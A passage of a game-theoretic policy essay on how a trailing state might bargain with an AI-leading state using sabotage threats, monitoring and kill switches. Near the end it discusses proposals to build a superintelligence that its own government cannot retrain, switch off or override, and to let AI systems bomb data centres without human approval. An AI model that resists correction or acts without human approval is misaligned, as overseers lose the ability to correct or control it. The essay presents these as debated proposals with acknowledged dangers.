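Suppose L offers T 6 units and T demands 25.5. If T waited peacefully, L would never give in, because it would receive payoffs at the 90-unit rate while waiting and only 74.5 if it conceded. If T attacks while it waits, L receives payoffs at the 50-unit rate, 24.5 less than if it conceded. T gets 1 instead of the 6 it could have by accepting L's offer, a loss of only 5. L therefore loses almost five times as much as T by waiting, while each would gain the same 19.5 units if the other gave in.

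In equilibrium, each party gives in at a random moment, at a rate just high enough to keep the other willing to wait. Since L loses so much by waiting, T's rate has to be almost five times L's. A rational T would probably have given in early, so a T that is still holding out soon looks truly obstinate. L takes much longer to acquire the same reputation. If real obstinacy is very rare on both sides, L concedes almost immediately.

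This mechanism works only if T can sustain its attack. If L repairs a flaw within a week, T gets at most a week of pressure from it. Iran's repeated strikes on Amazon's data centres lost most of their effect once customers had moved elsewhere. T would need to keep harming a programme that was adapting to the attacks, and L might retaliate throughout.

### When attacking serves T anyway

A stricter approach is to count only the attacks a party would want to make after a final breakdown. The disagreement point is then a Nash equilibrium of the conflict game, a pair of actions that are best replies to each other. Treutlein considers this a natural alternative to the disagreement point set by Nash's threats. In the sabotage example, T's best reply is to leave L alone, and T's share is 6 units.

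The result changes abruptly if T would gain from attacking. If T gained 1 unit from the attack instead of losing 1, the disagreement point would be 50 for L and 3 for T, and T would settle for 26.5. A 2-unit change in T's payoff from attacking thus raises its share by 20.5. If T neither gained nor lost from attacking, attacking and holding back would both be equilibria, and T's share could be either 26 or 6.

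An attack is most clearly in the attacker's own interest in a close race whose winner takes nearly everything. In the earlier example of a six-month delay, attacking raised T's expected payoff from 2 units to 12 if there was no deal, so T would attack whether or not it had promised to. T therefore still gets its settlement of 16.5 units when threats are not binding.

T may also prefer to attack if it expects to lose its independence. With the figures used earlier, it would strike if it had more than a 67% chance of stopping L's programme. A state already at war has less to lose, as Iran did in 2026. A government that resents L's success might attack for that reason alone. Sabotage would take 40 units from L and 1 from T, so T would carry it out if it valued each unit of L's loss at more than a fortieth of a unit of its own payoff.

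Theft is a weaker example. If T's agents can copy L's model weights, T gains from the break-in without having to destroy the originals. Its threat to destroy them is credible only if doing so would bring T something extra, such as time to use its copy before L moves further ahead.

L may not have to concede as much as an equal split implies. In the version of Schwarz and Sonin's model without risky steps, the victim adjusts its payments continuously and pays the aggressor only what the aggressor would have gained from war. Under those conditions, threatening an attack worth 1 unit to T would get T 1 unit, however much damage the attack would do to L.

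### The argument against rewarding threats

So far, L has taken T's threats as given and looked for the best response. L could also consider how its response affects what others prepare to do. Diffractor points out in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that when payoff is transferable, Nash's formula gives everyone a reason to invent nastier ways to hurt each other.

Diffractor traces the problem to Nash's axiom that losing options never helps a player. Yet a driver can gain from having no steering wheel, because a sensible driver coming the other way will swerve. Similarly, L might make large concessions to a T that couldn't stop its own attack, but not to a T that could choose not to launch one.

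Diffractor's first remedy is to use an equilibrium as the disagreement point and split the remaining gains equally. If talks broke down, each side would want to follow its own fallback plan, whereas under Nash's rule T would wish it had chosen a different one. Diffractor prefers a correlated equilibrium, in which the parties can coordinate using a shared random signal, such as a coin toss that both can see.

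Diffractor acknowledges that the remedy is incomplete. A conflict may have many equilibria, with no agreed way to choose a fair one, and it isn't clear how to extend the rule to more than two parties. Treutlein found that when there are several parties, cooperation between two of them may harm a third, and that sometimes, for every agreement that improves on the equilibrium for everyone, some group would do better on its own.

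One reader of Diffractor's post also objected that the parties would have an incentive to change their preferences before bargaining. T could put its sabotage programme under a commander who hates L and would enjoy using it. Under the equilibrium rule, that appointment could gain T about 20 units, so L would be rewarding spite instead of calculated threats.

Diffractor later proposed another solution, the ROSE value. In the simplest case, one party can act and the other can only pay. The acting party then receives what it could have gained by ignoring the other, and the paying party keeps the rest. Sabotage that lowers T's own payoff by 1 unit would therefore earn T nothing. An attack that raised T's payoff by 10 units and lowered L's by 100 would earn T 10 units, compared with 55 under Nash's rule. When both parties can act, the ROSE value averages their payoffs over the possible orders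 in which they could take the initiative.

The rule can protect against simple threats to destroy value, but it works less well against threats that depend on what the other side does, because these can look like offers of a reward. It can also underpay sellers in ordinary commerce. Suppose a baker has already baked a loaf and can only sell it or throw it away. The ROSE value gives him about a cent for it, since he would get nothing by refusing to sell. He could avoid this by agreeing on a price before buying the flour. L might similarly receive very little for technology that it had already developed and could share with T at no cost.

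### Refusing to pay

L could announce that it will never pay for protection from an attack that T has no independent reason to make. If T believes this, it doesn't build the capability, and L keeps 94 units.

The target has to establish its refusal before the other side commits itself to a threat. Schelling observes that being obstinate, or out of town, does no good after that. L might also limit what its negotiators can discuss. In Schelling's example, a country bargaining over tariffs on cheese and cars can protect itself against threats about other tariffs by sending representatives who have no authority to consider them. L could likewise send a delegation authorized to discuss only joint research and AI safety.

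L keeps 74.5 units if it concedes. If it refuses, it keeps 94 when T doesn't attack and 50 when T does. Refusing is therefore better only if the chance that T won't attack is above 56%. That chance is zero if T has already bound itself to attack after a refusal.

A softer policy is to concede only some of the time. Suppose you and another person have to split $10, and you both get nothing if either rejects the other's proposal. You consider $5 each fair, but the other person offers you $4 and would keep $6. If you accept with a probability slightly below five-sixths, you still get the $4 most of the time, but the other person expects slightly less than $5 and would have done better to make a fair offer.

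L can apply the same method to a threat of sabotage. T would get 6 units without a threat, 25.5 if it made the threat and L conceded, and 1 if L refused and T had to attack. L can therefore concede at most 20% of the time without letting T gain from the threat. If T asked for only 8 units, L could concede 71% of the time. If T instead threatened to escalate and demanded 18.5 units, L could concede about 76% of the time, because a refusal would be so disastrous for T.

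L therefore has to be firmest against the threats that T would lose least by carrying out. L could concede to the sabotage demand up to 41% of the time and still discourage T from building the capability, because T would also have to recover the 5 units it spent building it. But if L conceded that often, a T that already had the capability would gain by threatening to use it.

A policy like this is hard for a government to make credible. T must believe that L will leave the decision to chance and accept the attack if the result goes that way, but few leaders could tell their citizens that they had allowed an attack because of a random number, especially if they could have prevented it.

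### What counts as a threat?

Any policy of refusing threats needs a way to recognise them. In the equilibrium approach, an action isn't a mere threat if the party would take it anyway. By that test, L's decision to race ahead is legitimate, since L expects 90 units from racing. So is a decision to cut T off from advanced chips, if it helps L stay ahead. Yet T might regard both as threats to its security, and see sabotage as self-defence.

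The test thus favours whichever state can harm the other while pursuing its own interests. L can usually do this because its lead already comes at T's expense. T may have to give something up to do comparable harm, in which case its actions count as extortion under the same test.

The two states can also disagree in good faith about what is fair. Suppose L thinks T should get 6 units and T thinks it should get 20. If L followed the random policy above, it would agree to 20 units only 26% of the time. The other 74% of the time, T would attack if it had bound itself to its demand, even though neither state was trying to take advantage of the other. Negotiators might avoid many of these failures if they agreed on a standard of fairness before either state made a demand.

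AI negotiators might be able to make commitments that governments can't. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) considers AI agents that credibly bind themselves to bargaining procedures, possibly using tools that let them inspect each other. An agent's procedure could depend on its opponent's. For example, it might demand everything if it could prove that the opponent would give in, and otherwise refuse to take less than half.

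Such agents could make T's threats fully binding, as Nash assumed, but they could do the same for L's refusal. Which side commits first would then matter a great deal. An agent might close its information channels for a while to show that the other side cannot influence it by committing first. If both did this, they could lock in incompatible demands. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents will find an equilibrium.

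He also mentions surrogate goals, which could limit the damage from such failures. L would train its negotiating agent to treat some harmless event as a real loss, so that an opponent could threaten that event instead of something valuable. T could win the same concessions as before, but if bargaining failed and T carried out its threat, L would lose nothing it cared about. T would have to redirect its threat, though, which may be practical between two AI agents but is harder when the threat is to bomb a data centre.

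### What the capability is worth

The table compares T's settlement under these views. The last column gives T's gain over the 6 units it would have received unarmed, after subtracting the 5-unit cost of the capability. The third row uses the earlier example of an attack that delays L by six months.

| What happens if L and T don't agree | T's payoff before cost | T's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| T must carry out its sabotage threat | 25.5 | 14.5 |
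| T attacks only if it benefits, and sabotage would cost it 1 unit | 6 | −5 |
| T attacks only if it benefits, and a delay has a 25% chance of erasing L's lead | 16.5 | 5.5 |
| T can keep attacking while a long dispute continues | 6 to 26 | −5 to 15 |
| L refuses to pay, and T attacks | 1 | −10 |

If T cannot bind itself, it relies on L believing a threat that T wouldn't carry out. If L believes the threat, T gets 25.5 units. Otherwise, T backs down and gets 6. The investment is worthwhile if the chance that L believes the threat is above about 26%. If L conceded only as much as participants in the freer bargaining experiments did, that chance would have to be above 43%.

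If T binds itself to attack when L refuses, its threat is more convincing, but a refusal leaves T with 1 unit instead of 6. L then has to concede at least 41% of the time for the investment to be worthwhile. T should therefore bind itself only if doing so makes L considerably more likely to concede. A state that would gain from attacking anyway doesn't face this choice, and its spoiler capacity is the most likely to be worth the investment.

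## Would a share won by threats outlast them?

In Nash's model, the bargainers can rely on each other to keep their agreement. With the sabotage capability, the trailing power T gets 25.5 of the 100 units, but most of those would arrive years after the signing. T's ability to sabotage the leading power L's programme may not last that long. Once L's AI can find and block every attack, L loses nothing by cutting T's share.

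Such an agreement has a commitment problem because the party that will be stronger later cannot bind itself now to keep its word. States usually keep treaties partly because they would lose trade and allies by breaking them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* puts the chance that a state would gain a decisive advantage if it alone built superintelligence at more than 50%. No group of other states could punish a state with that advantage for breaking earlier promises. According to the essay, rivals might find another state's superintelligence quite acceptable if they could be sure of sharing the wealth and keeping their independence.

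### Why shifting power breaks agreements

Fearon described three commitment problems that can lead to war. A state may attack because it expects its rival to grow stronger, or because whoever strikes first has an advantage. Two states may fail to settle because each concession strengthens the side that receives it and lets that side demand more. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces all three to large, rapid shifts in power.

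Powell considers two parties who divide a flow of benefits. Each can use force to lock in a share, but force destroys part of the flow. The party that expects to grow stronger has to persuade the one that is strong today not to use force. It can hand over all of today's benefits and promise some of tomorrow's, but the strong party won't believe a promise that would later leave the rising party worse off than using force. If today's benefits and the believable part of the promise add up to less than the strong party can lock in now, it uses force. This can happen even if both know everything about each other and would prefer an enforceable deal.

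Under Powell's condition, bargaining breaks down when the growing party's secure payoff rises by more than an agreement would save. In the earlier example where delaying L's programme served T's interest, an attack would leave L with 79 units and T with 12, so an agreement would save 9. Once L is immune, it can secure 90 units on its own, 11 more than under attack. If almost none of the benefits arrive before L becomes immune, T does better to attack than to accept any promise L could make.

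The sabotage capability gives a different result. L's secure payoff would rise by 40 units, from 50 to 90, but an agreement saves more than that. It saves 49 units, because an attack would leave T with only 1. T still prefers a deal to an attack, though it may have to accept much less than 25.5.

In Powell's example of a territorial war, if war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a patient state will fight when it expects its rival's chance of victory to jump by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half the prize, no jump is large enough to make it fight. The more destructive a war over AI would be, the larger the jump a trailing state would tolerate before fighting.

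### How much L would have to pay at once

Suppose half of the 100 units arrive in each of two periods. In the first period, T's capability works, and an attack would make L lose 40 units over both periods. By the second period, L is immune. The capability is therefore worth 19.5 units to T now and nothing later. Assume that T has bound itself to carry out its threat, so only L's promise is in doubt.

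If L promises T 25.5% of each half, T receives 12.75 units in the first period and expects the same in the second. But L can then reopen the deal and offer only what an unarmed T would get, 6% of 50, or 3 units. T ends up with 15.75 units instead of 25.5, losing half of the 19.5 units its capability was worth.

If T foresees this, it will demand 22.5 units in the first period, its ordinary 3 plus the whole 19.5. It then gets 3 more in the second period, for a total of 25.5. L keeps 27.5 units in the first period and 47 in the second, or 74.5 in total, the same as under an enforceable deal.

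Early payment works only if L has enough to pay with. Let f be the fraction of the 100 units available before L becomes immune. If L gave up all of that, T would have 100f units, and would later get 6% of the rest. The most L can credibly give is therefore

100f + 6(1 − f) = 6 + 94f

T can get at most 6 + 94f, which reaches Nash's share of 25.5 only if f is at least about 21%. If f is lower, L can't pay T enough now to give it that share, and T has to settle for the maximum.

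| Fraction available before L is immune (f) | Most L can credibly give T | T's settlement | T's gain after the 5-unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53 | 25.5 | 14.5 |
| 20% | 24.8 | 24.8 | 13.8 |
| 10% | 15.4 | 15.4 | 4.4 |
| 5% | 10.7 | 10.7 | −0.3 |
| 1% | 6.9 | 6.9 | −4.1 |

A T that could get 12 units by attacking would reject the offers in the last two rows and attack. It accepts a deal only if f is at least 6.4%. (Powell's condition is more forgiving, because it lets L promise up to 10% of what remains, the most L could concede without preferring to walk away. The threshold is then 2.2%.)

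L might also concede less than 6% later. An unarmed T gets that much partly because both sides want to avoid the costs of a race, and those costs disappear once L has won. If L then conceded nothing, f would have to be at least 25.5% for T to receive its full share.

If the 100 units represent the long-term future, f is close to zero, because L cannot hand over other star systems before anyone can reach them. T could still use a temporary capability to obtain money or technology, but to secure a quarter of the distant future, it would need a way to hold L to the agreement after L had won.

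### The bargaining window

T's leverage lasts from the time its capability is ready until L becomes immune. If T starts building now, it may finish too late. If L has enough available to pay in advance, and π is the probability that T finishes and concludes a deal in time, T's expected gain is 19.5π − 5. The investment is worthwhile only if π is above about 26%.

L has a reason to draw out the talks because each month brings it closer to immunity, so T has a reason to open them before L's advantage is secure and to set a deadline. T may also be tempted to use its capability early, in the kind of last-chance attack discussed above.

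If the capability didn't expire, T would not need the whole 19.5 at once. L could transfer it in instalments, as in the deal over not building the capability.

A large payment in advance creates a problem for L too, because T could accept 22.5 units and then repeat the threat while its capability still worked. L might ask T to reveal its access to L's networks in exchange for the money, but whoever moved first would have to trust the other. Trading disclosures for money in small steps would limit what either could lose.

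### Paying in advance

A state can have this problem without being L's enemy. Forethought's 2026 essay on middle powers is about democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It predicts that American companies will build superintelligence and warns that the United States might eventually produce 99% of the world's output. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025.

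The essay proposes two stages, and success at either would be enough. Middle powers would first keep as much economic and military leverage as they could while AI advanced. They would then use that leverage to ensure that superintelligence, once built, refused to help the United States or China subdue them.

Their main leverage is that the United States needs their help to stay ahead of China. In return, they would demand access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces. If the United States refused, they could sell their chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. Forethought concedes that this threat is far outside what governments would now consider. The threat would also weaken once the United States could make its own chips.

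L could hand over part of the share early. The essay suggests that middle powers host secure data centres in return for guaranteed access, and buy large stakes in AI companies. But L may be able to take back much of what it hands over, or make it worthless. A data centre in Britain is worth less if its American owner stops supplying new models, and American law governs shares in American companies.

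Access might be enough even without later enforcement. Forethought argues that AI creates value only in combination with factories, skilled people, trusted brands and other assets, most of which are outside the United States. If AI companies also compete hard on price, much of the gain will go to the owners of those assets. In the two-period example, this would raise what L concedes later above 6%, so T would need less in advance. But this depends on L continuing to trade with countries it could easily do without.

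For a rival such as China, Fearon's third problem is the larger obstacle. Chips and models given to settle the dispute would also strengthen China, which could lead it to demand more. L might prefer to offer money or consumer goods, but a T that wants security may not accept them.

### Joint monitoring of compute

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A*, published in July 2026, recommends a deal between the United States and China. In its scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They would ban runaway improvement by AI systems that do AI research, make companies publish that research, and let other companies and countries catch up.

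The two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace existing ones and move them to data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the project's estimate that they could account for 98.5% of existing chips. A secret programme using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises the case made by Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan. The summary puts the initial monitoring equipment at less than $10 billion, with perhaps 0.1% to 1% added to the cost of each new data centre.

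Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose another design, a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous advances and keep today's safe applications available. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds workable ways to verify some AI agreements, but expects severe political resistance to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons. Those may be the systems T most wants to inspect.

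Monitoring can prevent a commitment problem from arising. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, describes a result by Debs and Monteiro about states that invest in military power. If everyone can see the investments before they shift the balance of power, a threatened state can deter them, so such a shift never causes a war. By this reasoning, if T could watch L approach immunity, it could insist on a settlement while its threat still worked.

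But T also needs a way to respond if L breaks the agreement. Monitoring can at best reveal the violation, and the evidence may be as hard to interpret as it would be for a state deciding whether to sabotage a rival.

Monitoring agreements may also collapse for unrelated reasons. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START treaties on nuclear arms lasted for decades before tensions over Ukraine led to their suspension in 2023, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. Actual diplomacy on AI is far less ambitious than Plan A. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends keeping the planned US–China dialogue to a modest exchange of technical practices, without arms-control negotiations.

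### Kill switches

A kill switch on L's data centres would give another state spoiler capacity with L's agreement. In Forethought's version, allies supply the United States with chips in return for access to its AI. If the United States withdrew that access once it had superintelligence, the allies could destroy its data centres.

Plan A gives the United States and China this power over each other, under the name "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country's new chips would stop working unless they kept receiving codes from the other. Each country would also build its new data centres where the other could easily seize them. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the scenario, which puts America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each owner would destroy its own chips before its rival could capture them. The aim is to return both countries to roughly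 the computing power they had before the deal, without missile strikes on either homeland.

A switch that worked indefinitely would solve the two-period problem, because L would have to keep sharing after it became immune to every other attack. But L would rarely agree to one voluntarily. In the sabotage example, if f is 5%, L keeps 89.3 units without a switch and only 74.5 with one.

L has more reason to agree if T would otherwise attack. If f is 5% and an attack would leave L with 79 units and T with 12, a switch makes possible a deal that gives L 83.5 and T 16.5, which is 4.5 more for each than they would have after an attack. Plan A also relies on the fear that a race would end with nobody in control of the AI.

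Even with that shared fear, the two governments may not agree on terms. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China would want access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that China may also doubt it is falling far enough behind to need a deal. Kokotajlo replies in the comments that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want one.

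Host countries could object too. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi quotes a critic who cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if Canada was chosen because it made a soft target. Zvi thinks the economic benefits could overcome this opposition.

The most serious doubt, which Tom Davidson examines in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, is whether anyone would use the switch. If China destroyed American data centres after a violation, the United States would destroy China's in return, so the logic of nuclear deterrence would discourage China from acting. China would have to accept an enormous and certain economic loss to stop a danger that its leaders might still be debating.

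Using the switch would also leave China further behind. In Plan A's figures for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power and China has 20%. Each would store some chips out of the other's reach, in proportion to what it had before the deal. If only those chips survived, China would fall from about half of America's computing power to a tenth. The destruction might have to include chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

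There might be very little time to decide. Plan A allows computing power to grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson calculates that a burst of AI progress that would once have taken a year could take about two weeks in 2033 and perhaps a day in 2040. A violator might disable the switch, copy its models elsewhere or send troops to guard its data centres before the other side acted. Davidson would rather restrict the growth of computing power and let software improve slowly, so that a broken deal would be less dangerous.

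Kokotajlo accepts that using the switch would cause huge losses, and regards this as useful. He told 80,000 Hours that governments should be willing to accept those losses to prevent something worse, such as a rival's bid for total control, but not to win a quarrel over tariffs. If other states were only mildly worried, they might let the violator proceed, which he still considers better than the present race. The plan's authors estimate a 5–20% chance that governments will adopt something like it.

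If the switch works as Kokotajlo intends, it protects T's independence much better than it protects T's share. Suppose L cuts T's second payment from 12.75 units to 3. Destroying L's data centres would not recover the missing 9.75 units, and T would lose its own data centres too, so T would probably do nothing. If L were about to conquer T, leaving it with −50 units, T would have far more reason to use the switch.

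### A nuclear force that survives

T can keep a nuclear arsenal without L's consent. Forethought recommends that middle powers preserve a second-strike capability, meaning enough weapons to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The weapons would strengthen their position when they demanded limits on superintelligence.

Nuclear weapons share the kill switch's limitation in a more extreme form. In the earlier escalation example, war leaves T with −33 units. T might risk war to avoid the −50 it would get under foreign rule, but a threat of nuclear war over 9.75 units of missing payments would be very hard to believe.

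T's nuclear deterrent might also lose its value at about the same time as its other leverage, if superintelligence could locate submarines or build reliable missile defences. Fearon doubts that any state could count on such a breakthrough. Most middle powers would first have to decide whether to acquire nuclear weapons. Of those Forethought has in mind, only Britain and France have them.

### AI that refuses to subdue other states

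In the second stage of Forethought's plan, L would limit its own future choices by building its superintelligence to refuse any request to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. L could still become far richer than everyone else. It could also instruct its AI to keep giving other countries equal access to new models, which would protect their prosperity as well as their independence.

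On the optimistic view, if the United States has no strong wish to conquer anyone, it would lose little by giving up the option, and in return it would gain other countries' cooperation and no longer have to fear attacks on its data centres.

But L could change its mind. For the restriction to be binding, the American government would have to be unable to retrain the AI, switch it off, override it with new laws, build a more powerful replacement or have the army destroy the computers it runs on. L would be handing political and military power to the AI permanently, which Forethought admits might seem insane to Americans. Nobody could correct the AI's aims if they were flawed.

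Other states could hardly verify such a transfer. They might inspect the AI's training and test whether it refused to help with an invasion, but they would also need to know that no combination of people and other AI systems in the United States could overpower it. Forethought compares this to predicting who would win a civil war. Monitoring chips is difficult too, but inspectors can at least count them.

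Other enforcement schemes lead to a similar transfer of power. To make the threat of destroying compute more credible, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. Under Plan A, governments would eventually give aligned AI the final say over matters like nuclear weapons, perhaps around 2040. Elected leaders would still set ordinary policy, but the AI could stop a leader from launching an unprovoked attack.

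Forethought expects any real transfer to be gradual, with no clear point at which people could no longer take back control. It advises middle powers to start early by asking to see the rules that govern AI used by the American government, and by arguing that military AI should obey international law. Middle powers lose leverage as the United States pulls ahead, so they would have to press L for an irrevocable commitment while they could still influence L. That may be before anyone knows how to build an AI that deserves such power.
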